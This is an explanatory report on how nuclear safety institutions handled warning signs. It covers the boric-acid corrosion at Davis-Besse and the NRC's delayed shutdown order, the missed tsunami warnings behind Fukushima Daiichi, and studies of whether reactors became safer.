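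The NRC also suggested more sensitive leak detectors. France and Sweden installed them, but no American operator did. It is unclear how much they would have helped. A 1994 report for the NRC described a monitor that could detect a leak of 0.001 gallons a minute, a twenty-fifth of the rate at which nozzle 3 leaked, but the agency later told GAO that such systems could not detect the small leaks typical of cracked nozzles. The French inspections cost more but were safer because they did not depend on anyone correctly predicting how the acid would behave.

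There were other reasons to doubt the prediction. In 1987 boric acid had corroded the reactor heads at Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey. The NRC described both cases in notices to operators, and in 1988 it asked them to show that they had programmes to control this kind of corrosion. Davis-Besse itself ran for about a year with a known leak at a steam generator, and by 1993 the acid had eaten more than an inch into the steel. In 1998 acid corroded the fasteners on a valve there, and the NRC cited the company. The company retrained its staff. In 2001, while acid was eating through its own reactor head, it gave a presentation on the dangers of boric acid to the industry's research institute.

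### What people at the plant saw

| When | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 and 1998 | Rust-coloured deposits on the head, although the joints above it were leaking little or not at all | The company blamed leaks from earlier years |
| 1998–2001 | Boric acid on the coolers that circulate air inside the containment building | Staff cleaned them 28 times, and the cleaning became routine |
| 1998–2002 | Boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors hundreds of times, and by 1999 the filters also held rust | NRC inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" |
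| From mid-1999 | Unidentified leakage of 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up from about 0.06 before 1998 | The NRC did not pursue it because its limit was 1 gallon |
| April 2000 | Photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head | The company cleaned only part of the head but recorded the job as done |

Most of these signs had a harmless explanation at first. Joints above the head had leaked throughout the plant's life, and a faulty relief valve caused much of the leakage in 1998. But after the company repaired that valve in 1999, leakage stayed at roughly three times its old level. The valve could no longer explain the leakage, and nobody connected the leakage with the rust and the clogged filters.

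A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the NRC's two resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant at the time. The regional inspector who oversaw the company's examination of the head that spring had not heard of the NRC's own letters and bulletins about boric acid. From 2000, a new oversight process kept minor matters out of inspection reports, so they no longer included the leakage, which was below the limit. When the plant shut down in 2002, workers removed 15 five-gallon buckets of boric acid from the coolers and about 900 pounds from the head.

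### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

In spring 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles instead of along them. The pressure in a reactor can blow a nozzle out of the head if such a crack grows far enough. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

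The NRC's staff had good reason to expect cracks at Davis-Besse, because by the end of November every other American plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor had found some. In September the staff had judged the delay against five safety principles, such as keeping adequate safety margins, and concluded that the plant met only one. They later decided it probably did not meet that one either.

NRC officials nevertheless believed that they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order the plant to shut down for breaking the rule against leaks. They could not get that proof unless the plant shut down for an inspection. They therefore drafted an order on the grounds that a hazardous condition might exist. Issuing it would have been unusual, since the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down before, Peach Bottom in 1987.

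At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and to assign someone to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials described the measures as "window dressing", because a few weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow the cracks. The NRC later learned that the person assigned to emergency cooling would also have other duties.

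Risk assessment played some part in the decision, though officials disagreed about how much. The NRC's staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a leak. They combined this with FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak would lead to core damage 1 time in 370, which gives a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. They put the added risk for the seven extra weeks at about 1 in 200,000, though scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives a slightly higher risk, about 1 in 140,000. The NRC's guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a maximum of 1 in 2 million, so even the lower estimate was ten times the suggested maximum.

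The estimate also left out corrosion of the head. GAO's three consultants, all engineering professors, thought the estimate was probably so uncertain that its value was questionable. NRC officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. They did not write down their reasons at the time, and FirstEnergy received the NRC's assessment a year after the decision.

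In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to reduce the financial effect on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the denial. GAO said the way the NRC had reached the decision lacked credibility, though it did not necessarily think the decision was wrong given what the NRC knew.

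The delay probably added little damage. Even at four inches a year, acid would have removed only about half an inch of steel in seven weeks, and the cavity had been growing for years. But the NRC did not know about the cavity when it agreed to the delay, so it was lucky that the lining held during those weeks.

### INPO's part

INPO's opinion of Davis-Besse before 2002 is much less well documented than its opinion of Peach Bottom, but its record of sending out warnings is clearer. The NRC's task force counted 18 INPO documents between 1981 and 2002, mostly about boric acid corrosion. In 1993 pressurized-water plants also received a detailed account of the crack at Bugey and the French inspections, with a request that operators look for better ways to find cracks.

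The information about Bugey therefore reached the right companies, and the failure came in the last two of the six steps, acting on a warning and checking the result. INPO's evaluators are supposed to do that checking. They probably visited Davis-Besse at least once while the acid was corroding the reactor head, but no visit led the company to find the leak.

In November 2002 INPO sent its members a report on Davis-Besse and asked them to discuss the case with managers and supervisors, assess their own safety culture, and list any abnormal conditions they could not readily explain. The list was sensible because one made at Davis-Besse would have included the clogged filters. In 2004 INPO published principles for a strong safety culture, which gave its evaluators and members a common description of what to look for.

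### Did vigilance decay?

One explanation for Davis-Besse is that people grow careless when nothing goes badly wrong for a long time, as Mike Harrison of Sizewell B warned in 2003. American companies had gone 23 years without an accident like Three Mile Island, and several figures suggest that the NRC was paying less attention than before:

- The NRC's inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001.
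- In 1999 the NRC closed the office it had created after Three Mile Island to analyse operating experience. The office had about 33 staff, and the NRC gave efficiency as the reason.
- In 1991 the NRC wrote a procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programmes. Its inspectors never used the procedure at Davis-Besse, and the agency cancelled it in 2001 because they seldom used it anywhere.
- The NRC identified between 19 and 56 new generic safety issues in most years from 1983 to 1991, but an average of only 3.4 a year from 1992 to 2001.

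FirstEnergy's good reputation also made problems at Davis-Besse less likely to be found. The NRC considered the company a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors to the plant and spent less time discussing it. The inspectors then found fewer problems, which reinforced the reputation. During the refuelling of April 2000, when rust was visible on the reactor head, the NRC had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse, and its regional office was busy with plants it considered worse.

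The restart schedule limited how much acid workers could clean off the head. Managers repeatedly restarted the reactor knowing it had leaks. The task force also found that the plant's engineers were overstretched and that the company treated the symptoms of problems to avoid interrupting production.

The rival explanation is that Davis-Besse was an isolated case of a badly run plant. Every other Babcock & Wilcox plant in the United States also had cracked nozzles and the same regulator, yet none had a cavity like this. Earlier leaks from Alloy 600 nozzles at other plants had not caused significant corrosion of this kind either. It is also not obvious that Davis-Besse had ever been vigilant, since the plant had lost all its feedwater in 1985.

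Some of the NRC's weaknesses were old. In 1984 GAO criticized how the agency used operating experience, and in 1986, 1995 and 1997 it criticized the agency for not assessing plant managers. The operating-experience office had not singled out boric acid for much closer attention even before it closed. The drop in new generic issues may also have meant that engineers had already found most of the important ones, and the NRC could reasonably argue that plants had become safer and needed less inspection.

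Poor management at the plant best explains why the cavity formed at Davis-Besse rather than at Oconee. The decline in oversight helps explain why nobody outside the company stopped it for four years, but the figures do not prove that more inspection would have stopped it. The NRC's inspectors believed that dry boric acid on a hot reactor head was harmless, so even an inspector with twice as much time would probably have seen the photographs and taken no action.

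### Restart, penalties and new rules

FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to restart the reactor. It bought a new head, replaced the plant's management and changed the programmes that should have found the corrosion. Safety culture was one of the last issues to be settled. In a survey in November 2003, about 17% of the workforce still believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004 on condition that outside experts assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. The shutdown and restart preparations had cost about $640 million.

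In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, had accused the company of "deliberate neglect". The convictions support the narrower charge that people at the company deceived the NRC about how well they had examined the head. The NRC could have caught the deception in 2001, since its task force later found that the plant's own records differed from what the company had told the agency.

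The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC accepted all but two. From February 2003 it required operators to examine reactor heads much more thoroughly, which brought American practice closer to what France had done since the early 1990s. The NRC also trained inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid and began planning a central clearing house for operating experience, four years after closing the office that had done that work. GAO worried that the agency would run short of staff, because some of the changes would take at least 200 extra inspection hours per reactor each year.

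GAO also wanted written guidance on when to shut down a plant, and a method for assessing an operator's safety culture before equipment began to fail. The NRC rejected both in 2004. It said its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient and that judging a company's internal workings would amount to managing the plant. The second objection was not very convincing, since regulators in Finland, Canada and several other countries already assessed safety culture or reviewed operators' own assessments of it. The NRC had also just spent months examining safety culture at Davis-Besse, and in 2006 it added safety culture to its oversight of every plant.

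FirstEnergy's replacement head came from an unfinished plant in Michigan and had nozzles made of the same alloy as the original's. In March 2010, inspectors found cracks in 24 of the 69 nozzles, this time before acid had seriously damaged the steel. The company repaired the nozzles and replaced the head again in 2011.

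## Fukushima Daiichi as a test of the institutions built after Chernobyl

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its reactors melted down. By then operators had been exchanging event reports through WANO for about two decades, and governments had been doing so through the Incident Reporting System for longer. Reports of floods at French and Indian plants had reached the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its own engineers had calculated that a tsunami could flood the site. Most of the warnings reached TEPCO, but nobody outside the company made sure that it acted on them.

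### The accident

At 14:46 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, struck off the coast. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake cut all six lines supplying power from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as they should. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later.

TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and later raised its estimate to 6.1 metres. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Acton and Hibbs 2012), reports that the actual tsunami was about 13 metres high just before it reached land, and that on much of the site the water rose to 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres and the main buildings at 10. Eleven of the twelve emergency generators in service failed. At Units 1 and 2 the batteries flooded too, so their shared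 control room lost its instruments.

Fuel damage began at Unit 1 three or four hours after the earthquake, at Unit 3 after about 43 hours and at Unit 2 after about 77. Workers searched the plant for batteries, including those in their own cars, to power a few gauges. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three of the reactor buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. In June 2011 the Japanese government estimated that the release of radioactive material to the air was about 15% of Chernobyl's.

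A Japanese government committee criticised crews at Units 1 and 3 for delays in cooling the reactors. Acton and Hibbs thought it unfair to put much of the blame on the crews, because the one at Unit 1 had no good reason to suspect that the emergency cooling had failed until the fuel was about to be damaged. Their argument is persuasive for Unit 1 but less so for Units 2 and 3, where there was more than a day to prepare. The best chance of preventing the accident had come years earlier.

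### Floods at Blayais and Madras

In December 1999 a storm surge at the Blayais plant in western France overtopped the dikes and flooded rooms containing safety equipment at two reactors. The storm also blocked road access to the site. French regulators ordered the operator, Électricité de France (EDF), to reassess the flood risk at all 19 of its nuclear sites. Over seven years EDF raised dikes, fitted watertight doors and sealed the gaps where pipes and cables entered buildings. The work cost 110 million euros, or about 6 million per site.

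Five years later the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. The crew kept the fuel cool, and the event rated 0, the lowest score on the international event scale. The operator still installed another diesel generator two metres above ground level, moved backup power supplies higher and built a tsunami wall.

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described the floods at Blayais and Madras in the public summaries they issue every three years. The Nuclear Energy Agency, to which Japan belongs, had also studied Blayais between 1999 and 2001. TEPCO's staff screened both events for lessons. According to the IAEA's technical volume on the accident, they decided that Madras needed no further study because it had rated 0 on the International Nuclear Event Scale. But the scale is meant to tell the public how serious an event is, not to help operators choose which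 events to study. A precursor analyst would have asked what a flood a few metres higher would have done.

Japanese industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that the country's experts knew about Blayais but had not rigorously re-examined flood protection at their own plants. Belgium used Blayais when it reassessed its seven reactors in 2006 and 2007, although its operator had not carried out all the recommendations by 2011.

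TEPCO did learn from damage to one of its own plants. In July 2007 an earthquake shook its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on Japan's west coast, harder than the designers had allowed for. TEPCO then built earthquake-resistant emergency buildings at all its plants and added connections so that portable pumps could supply water to the reactors. These improvements helped considerably during the 2011 accident.

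The IAEA noticed that in all three cases, operators gave more weight to events in their own country than to events abroad. The French acted on a French flood, the Indians on an Indian one and the Japanese on a Japanese earthquake. Three cases are not many, and an operator has to repair its own plant anyway, but American companies had responded in much the same way to the cracked nozzle at Bugey, in France.

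TEPCO also had a warning from Fukushima Daiichi itself, so distance does not explain everything. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it got into the room that held the emergency power equipment, which was still in the basement twenty years later.

TEPCO's investigation, which the IAEA summarises, gave several other reasons. The people who screened foreign events were in departments that did not answer to those running the plants, and senior managers were not closely involved. The company's risk assessments left out external floods and made it overconfident. It was reluctant to spend money on work that did not improve production. TEPCO also had a reason not to look too closely for weaknesses, because it feared that publicly admitting one would lead people to conclude that the plant was unsafe, and might result in a long shutdown or expensive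 modifications.

### The 869 earthquake and the 15-metre calculation

TEPCO based its original figure of 3.1 metres on the height, measured at a nearby port, of the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. Relying on historical records was normal practice in the 1960s. But written records for the coast near the plant were sparse, and the largest tsunamis might be more than a thousand years apart.

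In the decade before the accident, Japanese researchers found sediment that tsunamis appeared to have left around Miyagi, north of Fukushima. They concluded that huge waves had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently after an earthquake in 869. In 2002 a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, proposed a model in which an earthquake off Fukushima could cause a large tsunami. TEPCO preferred a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published the same year, which assumed no such earthquake there because none was on record. Using that method, TEPCO estimated a tsunami height of 5.7 metres.

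In 2008 TEPCO used the government body's model to simulate a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima. The simulated tsunami flooded the site to about 15 metres above sea level, high enough to inundate the main buildings. TEPCO did not trust the result and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the model. The review was still under way in March 2011. In the meantime, TEPCO raised the motors of some seawater pumps to match its official estimate of 6.1 metres but took no measures against a 15-metre flood.

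Acton and Hibbs say the calculation assumed a repeat of the 869 earthquake, while the IAEA later said it was based on the government model. The difference matters a little, because a company can dismiss a hypothetical earthquake more easily than one that has already happened.

TEPCO could reasonably wait for better science before deciding on a huge sea wall, but it had little reason to put off watertight doors or a generator on higher ground. If a flood that would destroy the cooling came once in a thousand years, the chance of core damage from flooding alone would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for all causes in the American NRC's guidance. The chance of such a flood would be about 0.3% during the three years that TEPCO waited and about 4% over a forty-year operating life. This calculation is rough, because not every tsunami recorded in the sediment was necessarily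 that high at the plant. It suggests that TEPCO was unlucky in the timing but had been taking a large risk for decades.

TEPCO reported the calculation to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. This left NISA little time to respond to it, although the IAEA criticises the agency for not requiring prompt action on the new estimates. NISA's worse failing was not asking earlier how high a tsunami could reach at the plant. A senior NISA official confirmed to Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any study of the question. In February 2011 NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment and did not reconsider the tsunami risk.

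### The American measures known as B.5.b

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site to fire or explosion. The requirements became known as B.5.b, after their section of the order. They included portable pumps and instructions for cooling the fuel when normal power and controls were gone. The NRC kept most of the details secret so that attackers could not use them.

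An American safety expert told Acton and Hibbs that American officials had encouraged Japan to take similar steps. NISA learned of the measures but did not tell TEPCO about them. One Japanese executive said that the industry had seen no direct relationship between security and safety, and so had failed to consider how the American approach could improve safety.

Unlike information about the floods, the B.5.b instructions were restricted, so WANO and the Incident Reporting System could not circulate them. They could reach Japanese operators only through NISA, which did not pass them on. The NRC could probably have told foreign operators to keep a portable pump and practise using it without revealing anything useful to a terrorist.

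It is uncertain whether the measures would have saved the reactors. Inspections after the accident suggested that some American plants had equipment that might have saved them. But any pumps at Fukushima would have had to survive the flood, and crews would have had about three hours to connect them at Unit 1, in the dark and among debris. Units 2 and 3 would have had a better chance of being saved.

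Japan's rules also required much less of a plant that lost all alternating-current power. Since 1988 the NRC had required American plants to cope with such a loss for four to eight hours. The Japanese guide referred to a "short-term" loss, which the industry took to mean thirty minutes or less because the Japanese grid was so reliable. Some European experts thought the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi probably met the American standard anyway. If so, adopting the NRC's 1988 rule would have made little difference.

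### What the reviewers had examined

In 2002 TEPCO's top executives resigned after the company and NISA confirmed that nuclear staff had hidden information from regulators for more than a decade. They had failed to report equipment changes and had falsified records. Many of the concealed repairs had little to do with safety, and the rules required plants to get approval even for minor work. But at Fukushima Daiichi employees had also falsified a test of whether a reactor's containment leaked. Staff at other Japanese utilities had been deceptive in similar ways, apparently to a lesser degree.

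The scandal should have made outside reviewers wary of trusting TEPCO. But WANO's teams did not yet review design or siting, so they were not required to ask whether 6.1 metres was a sensible figure. They do check how a plant uses operating experience, so they could have asked what TEPCO had done in response to Blayais. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did.

The IAEA's OSART missions left a similar gap. A full mission covers ten areas, including maintenance, emergency planning and the use of operating experience, according to an IAEA report that TEPCO posted after the accident. Flooding and other site hazards are not among them.

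A different kind of IAEA team, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, examined Japan's regulatory system in June 2007. It found that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents beyond those in a plant's design, because its plants were "considered to be adequately safe". This gap mattered as much as the flood defences at any one plant, which such a review would not have checked. The team suggested that NISA develop a systematic approach to accidents beyond the design. It also asked for a clearer division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, and for inspectors to have more freedom over when and where they inspected.

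The IAEA acknowledged in 2015 that the suggestion about severe accidents had led to no further work. The 2007 team had also been rather generous about NISA's independence. It concluded that NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, was effectively independent in its decisions, although the law should say so more clearly. Yet NISA declined to support an emergency drill that combined an earthquake with an unrelated nuclear accident, on the grounds that the scenario could worry local residents unnecessarily.

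### Plants that came through

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the coast, lost four of its five power lines but escaped serious damage. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had raised its tsunami estimate much faster than TEPCO had.

| Year of estimate | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 and 1970 | 3.1 m | About 3 m |
| 1987 | No new estimate | 9.1 m |
| 1994 | 3.5 m | No new estimate |
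| 2002 | 5.7 m | 13.6 m |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | No new estimate |

Before construction, a civil engineer at Tohoku Electric who knew the local history of tsunamis had insisted on a higher site, farther from the sea. One official told Acton and Hibbs that managers there may have listened because local people took part in the decision, whereas TEPCO decided such things in Tokyo. Geography also helped. The IAEA attributes much of the gap between the two companies' estimates to the different shapes of the coastlines.

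Tokai-2, about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, is a better example of a cheap precaution that worked. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, had built a wall to protect the pits that held the seawater pumps and was sealing the openings around the pipes. Workers had finished only one pit when the tsunami came. Water entered the unfinished pit and disabled a pump that cooled one diesel generator. The pumps in the finished pit survived and kept the other two generators running. Without the work, the plant would almost certainly have lost all three.

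TEPCO's own Fukushima Daini plant, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, also avoided a meltdown. The tsunami there was about 9 metres high and the plant stood on ground at 12 metres, so luck played a part. But the staff handled the emergency well. They checked that a new source of cooling water worked before they stopped using the old one, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Wrap-up and Recommendations*. At Daiichi, where conditions were much worse, staff failed to do this, which left one reactor without water for more than six hours.

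### Could TEPCO have prevented it?

Japan's parliament chartered its first independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate the accident. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and two doctors. After about six months, NAIIC (2012) delivered the harshest verdict, finding that the government, the regulators and TEPCO had "betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents" and that the accident was clearly "man-made", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). The commission held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that NISA had fallen under the influence of the company it regulated, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

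Acton and Hibbs also blame TEPCO and NISA but are more careful about hindsight. They deliberately write that better methods "might" have predicted the wave, not that they "would" have. They are more confident that known engineering measures would have protected the plant. At Chinshan in Taiwan, where the reactors have essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi's Units 2 and 3, the owner had put backup gas turbines 22 metres above the sea and water reservoirs at 62 metres. Chinshan has steeper ground, but TEPCO could have made other changes, such as sealing its generator rooms.

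In its 2015 report, the IAEA put more emphasis on the belief, shared by operators, regulators and the government, that Japanese plants were too safe for an accident on this scale. Because they all assumed this, none of them challenged the others. The IAEA added that some of the causes were not unique to Japan. This account explains why so many competent people did so little, but it can obscure who was responsible. TEPCO's engineers did challenge the assumption in 2008, and the company then chose to wait.

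The hazard was uncertain enough to excuse TEPCO for not knowing that the tsunami would come, but TEPCO should still have installed cheap protection in case one did. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, and two months before the disaster the government's research body was still predicting one of about magnitude 7.5 off neighbouring Miyagi. But magnitude 9 earthquakes had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings. TEPCO also did not need to foresee an earthquake that large, because its own 2008 calculation showed that one of magnitude 8.3 could produce a tsunami about 15 metres high.

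Japanese utilities, unlike nearly all others, faced unlimited liability for an accident, apparently because they had asked for it to show local people how confident they were. This might have been expected to make TEPCO more careful. The accident therefore counts against the view that operators would be careful enough if they had to pay for all the damage, although no company can pay more than it owns. Japan's demanding regulations might also have been expected to make TEPCO more careful, but they encouraged what the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a private body that reviewed the disaster after ten years, calls a "homework style". Operators treated meeting the requirements as the goal and believed that a plant that met them was safe. The commission adds that the regulatory policy let power companies excuse themselves by saying that they had kept to the government's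 standards.

### What changed afterwards

Within two months, every nuclear plant in the world except Fukushima had sent WANO a detailed response to its first recommendations, according to the World Nuclear Association. In October 2011 the members approved broader reforms. WANO shortened the interval between reviews and added plant design and preparations for severe accidents to what its teams examine. It also planned to set up a worldwide system for responding to events, penalize members that did not comply, and nearly triple its staff to about 350.

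WANO said that Fukushima "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed "gaps" in its work. This is fair to the reviewers, who were not supposed to examine flood defences, but less convincing as a defence of the members, who had decided what the reviews would cover and kept design out of them for two decades after Chernobyl.

Outsiders can see that WANO changed its rules but can hardly judge how strictly it applies them. The World Nuclear Association says the reviews now include "some design matters", so it is unclear whether a review team today would question the tsunami height a plant had assumed. The IAEA has partly filled this gap with missions that check a plant's design and site against the natural hazards there.

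The European Union's stress tests were more open. Starting in 2011, operators had to show what would happen at each plant in an extreme earthquake or flood, or if it lost all power or its normal source of cooling water. National regulators checked the answers, experts from other countries reviewed them, and the reports were public. Acton and Hibbs read the early reports and found that German rules did not require a second source of cooling, and that in France only the reactor then under construction at Flamanville had one. At one Swiss plant, regulators ordered mobile pumps at once and a full alternative to river water later.

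French regulators planned about a hundred new rules, and EDF expected to spend around 10 billion euros on its 58 reactors. This was about ninety times the cost of its programme after Blayais, which suggests that operators can learn from a foreign accident if it is severe enough. EDF was supposed to install an additional protected diesel generator at every reactor by the end of 2018, but finished about two years late. In 2014 governments reported to one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that they had added backup power and cooling and reassessed natural hazards, but each government was reporting on its own country's plants.

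Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its 2013 rules required plants to protect against tsunamis and severe accidents. Japanese operators also announced a new body modelled on INPO, with more authority than their existing one. Some early measures owed more to public pressure than to analysis. Shortly after the accident, NISA told coastal plants to build sea walls at least 15 metres high, although the right height depends on the site.

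The Incident Reporting System, which had circulated reports about Blayais and Madras, changed less. In 2011 the IAEA began letting countries record what they had done about each report, so that others could see whether anyone had acted. In 2013 it circulated about 80 reports and received 15 of these responses, from six countries.

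## Whether reactors became safer, and how much the institutions contributed

American reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than in the late 1970s, produce more electricity, and expose workers to less radiation. INPO and stricter regulation probably deserve a good part of the credit, although nobody has separated their effect from that of better equipment or the profit in keeping a plant running. How far the risk of a meltdown has fallen is much less certain, because there have been too few meltdowns to measure it.

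### Scrams, output and doses

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) covers 47 American plants from 1976 to 1991. Its counts work out at about 5.4 unplanned scrams per plant per year before 1980 and 1.8 after 1985. The NRC's later figures, in *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, cover only automatic scrams. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, compiled from NRC reports, lists 464 automatic scrams between 2011 and June 2026, or about 0.3 per reactor per year. The improvement therefore seems to have levelled off by about 2008.

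| American plants | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams per reactor per year | 0.64 in 1999, 0.29 in 2008 | About 0.3 (average, 2011 to June 2026) |
| Output as a share of capacity | 48% in 1971, about 90% in the 2000s | 91.4% in 2025 |
| Reactors in the NRC's top performance category | 85 of 94 in 2024 | 90 of 95 in 2025 |

The early output figure comes from Reliabilityweb, and the latest comes from NukeWorker's *Nuclear Industry Statistics & Benchmarks*. The NRC's ratings come from Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). According to the NRC, the average number of significant events a year has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years, and workers' radiation doses are a small fraction of what was normal in 1985.

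The ratings are the weakest of these measures because they depend on what inspectors find, as Davis-Besse showed. If the NRC inspects plants less, as it now plans to, a high share of top ratings will be weaker evidence of safety.

WANO's indicators show a similar trend in less detail. An undated article by World Construction Network reported that scrams, radiation doses and lost output had improved steadily for several years and were levelling off. WANO now follows about 60 indicators, including maintenance backlogs, according to NucNet, but outsiders mostly have to rely on cruder figures. One is average output worldwide, which World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* puts at 83.7% of capacity, up from 82.9% the year before.

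### Unplanned outages after Three Mile Island

Simple averages can mislead, because a plant that is shut for a year cannot scram. The risk also changes over a run. It is high just after a restart, then falls, and rises again if the plant runs for a long time. David and his co-authors allowed for this with a proportional hazards model:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(α + xβ)

Here λ(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage at time t after a restart, and λ₀(t) is the typical pattern of that risk over a run. The term xβ adjusts for factors such as the time since the last refuelling. Each plant has its own α in each of three periods, so comparing a plant's three values shows how its risk changed. If α falls by 0.69, the risk halves.

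Across 5,349 runs, average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44 to 54%). Twenty-seven of the 47 plants showed a statistically significant improvement, and none became significantly worse. Peach Bottom's two reactors did not improve significantly, which fits INPO's poor opinion of the plant.

David and colleagues gave two reasons for crediting the reforms. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly later, but these plants improved faster after 1985, when simulators and new training programmes were coming into use. Improvement was also greatest at the plants with the worst records, where INPO and the NRC had the most reason to intervene.

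The first reason is stronger than the second. A plant that has had a few unusually bad years tends to have more ordinary ones afterward, so the worst plants would probably have improved somewhat anyway. David and his colleagues replied that, by the same logic, the best plants should have become worse, and they had not. But if risk was falling everywhere, the general improvement could have offset any such decline.

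Their evidence on management is more persuasive. In ten of eleven groups of reactors that shared a site and an owner, the reactors performed alike, while similar reactors under different owners could perform very differently. The likeness within groups is partly due to the reactors having the same design and age, but the evidence still supports INPO's view that how a company runs its plant matters a great deal.

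Three Mile Island Unit 1 had the lowest outage risk in the sample before the accident, a quarter of the average, yet it had the same valve flaw as Unit 2, the reactor that melted. Fewer outages are good for safety because each one stresses the equipment and gives the crew another chance to make a mistake, but a plant with few outages can still have a serious hidden fault.

### When plants had to compete

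From the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed under price regulation over the same years. This comparison removes the effect of any trend that affected both groups equally.

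In an earlier version of the study, Hausman estimated that the transfers reduced unplanned power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. The estimates were imprecise, but she could rule out even moderate increases. Output at the transferred plants rose by about 10 percentage points over the same period. Her explanation was that an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever the plant stops, while a regulated utility may be able to pass some of the cost on to its customers.

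Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies support the claim that competition did little harm more strongly than the claim that it improved safety.

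Hausman cautioned that the profit motive encourages safety only if a strict regulator can shut an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to close a plant for good has less reason to pay for repairs. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, in which the owner would pay for only part of the damage.

### Fewer accidents, larger losses

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured the cost of nuclear accidents worldwide, including those at fuel plants and other nuclear facilities. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then stayed at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide.

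The median cost of an accident also fell after Three Mile Island, to less than a third of its earlier level, but the costliest accidents became a larger part of the total. The researchers described the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is proportional to x^−α. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.55, accidents costing ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer (10^0.55), so one disaster can cost more than all the small accidents the industry has prevented would have. Without accounting for any improvements since 2011, they estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

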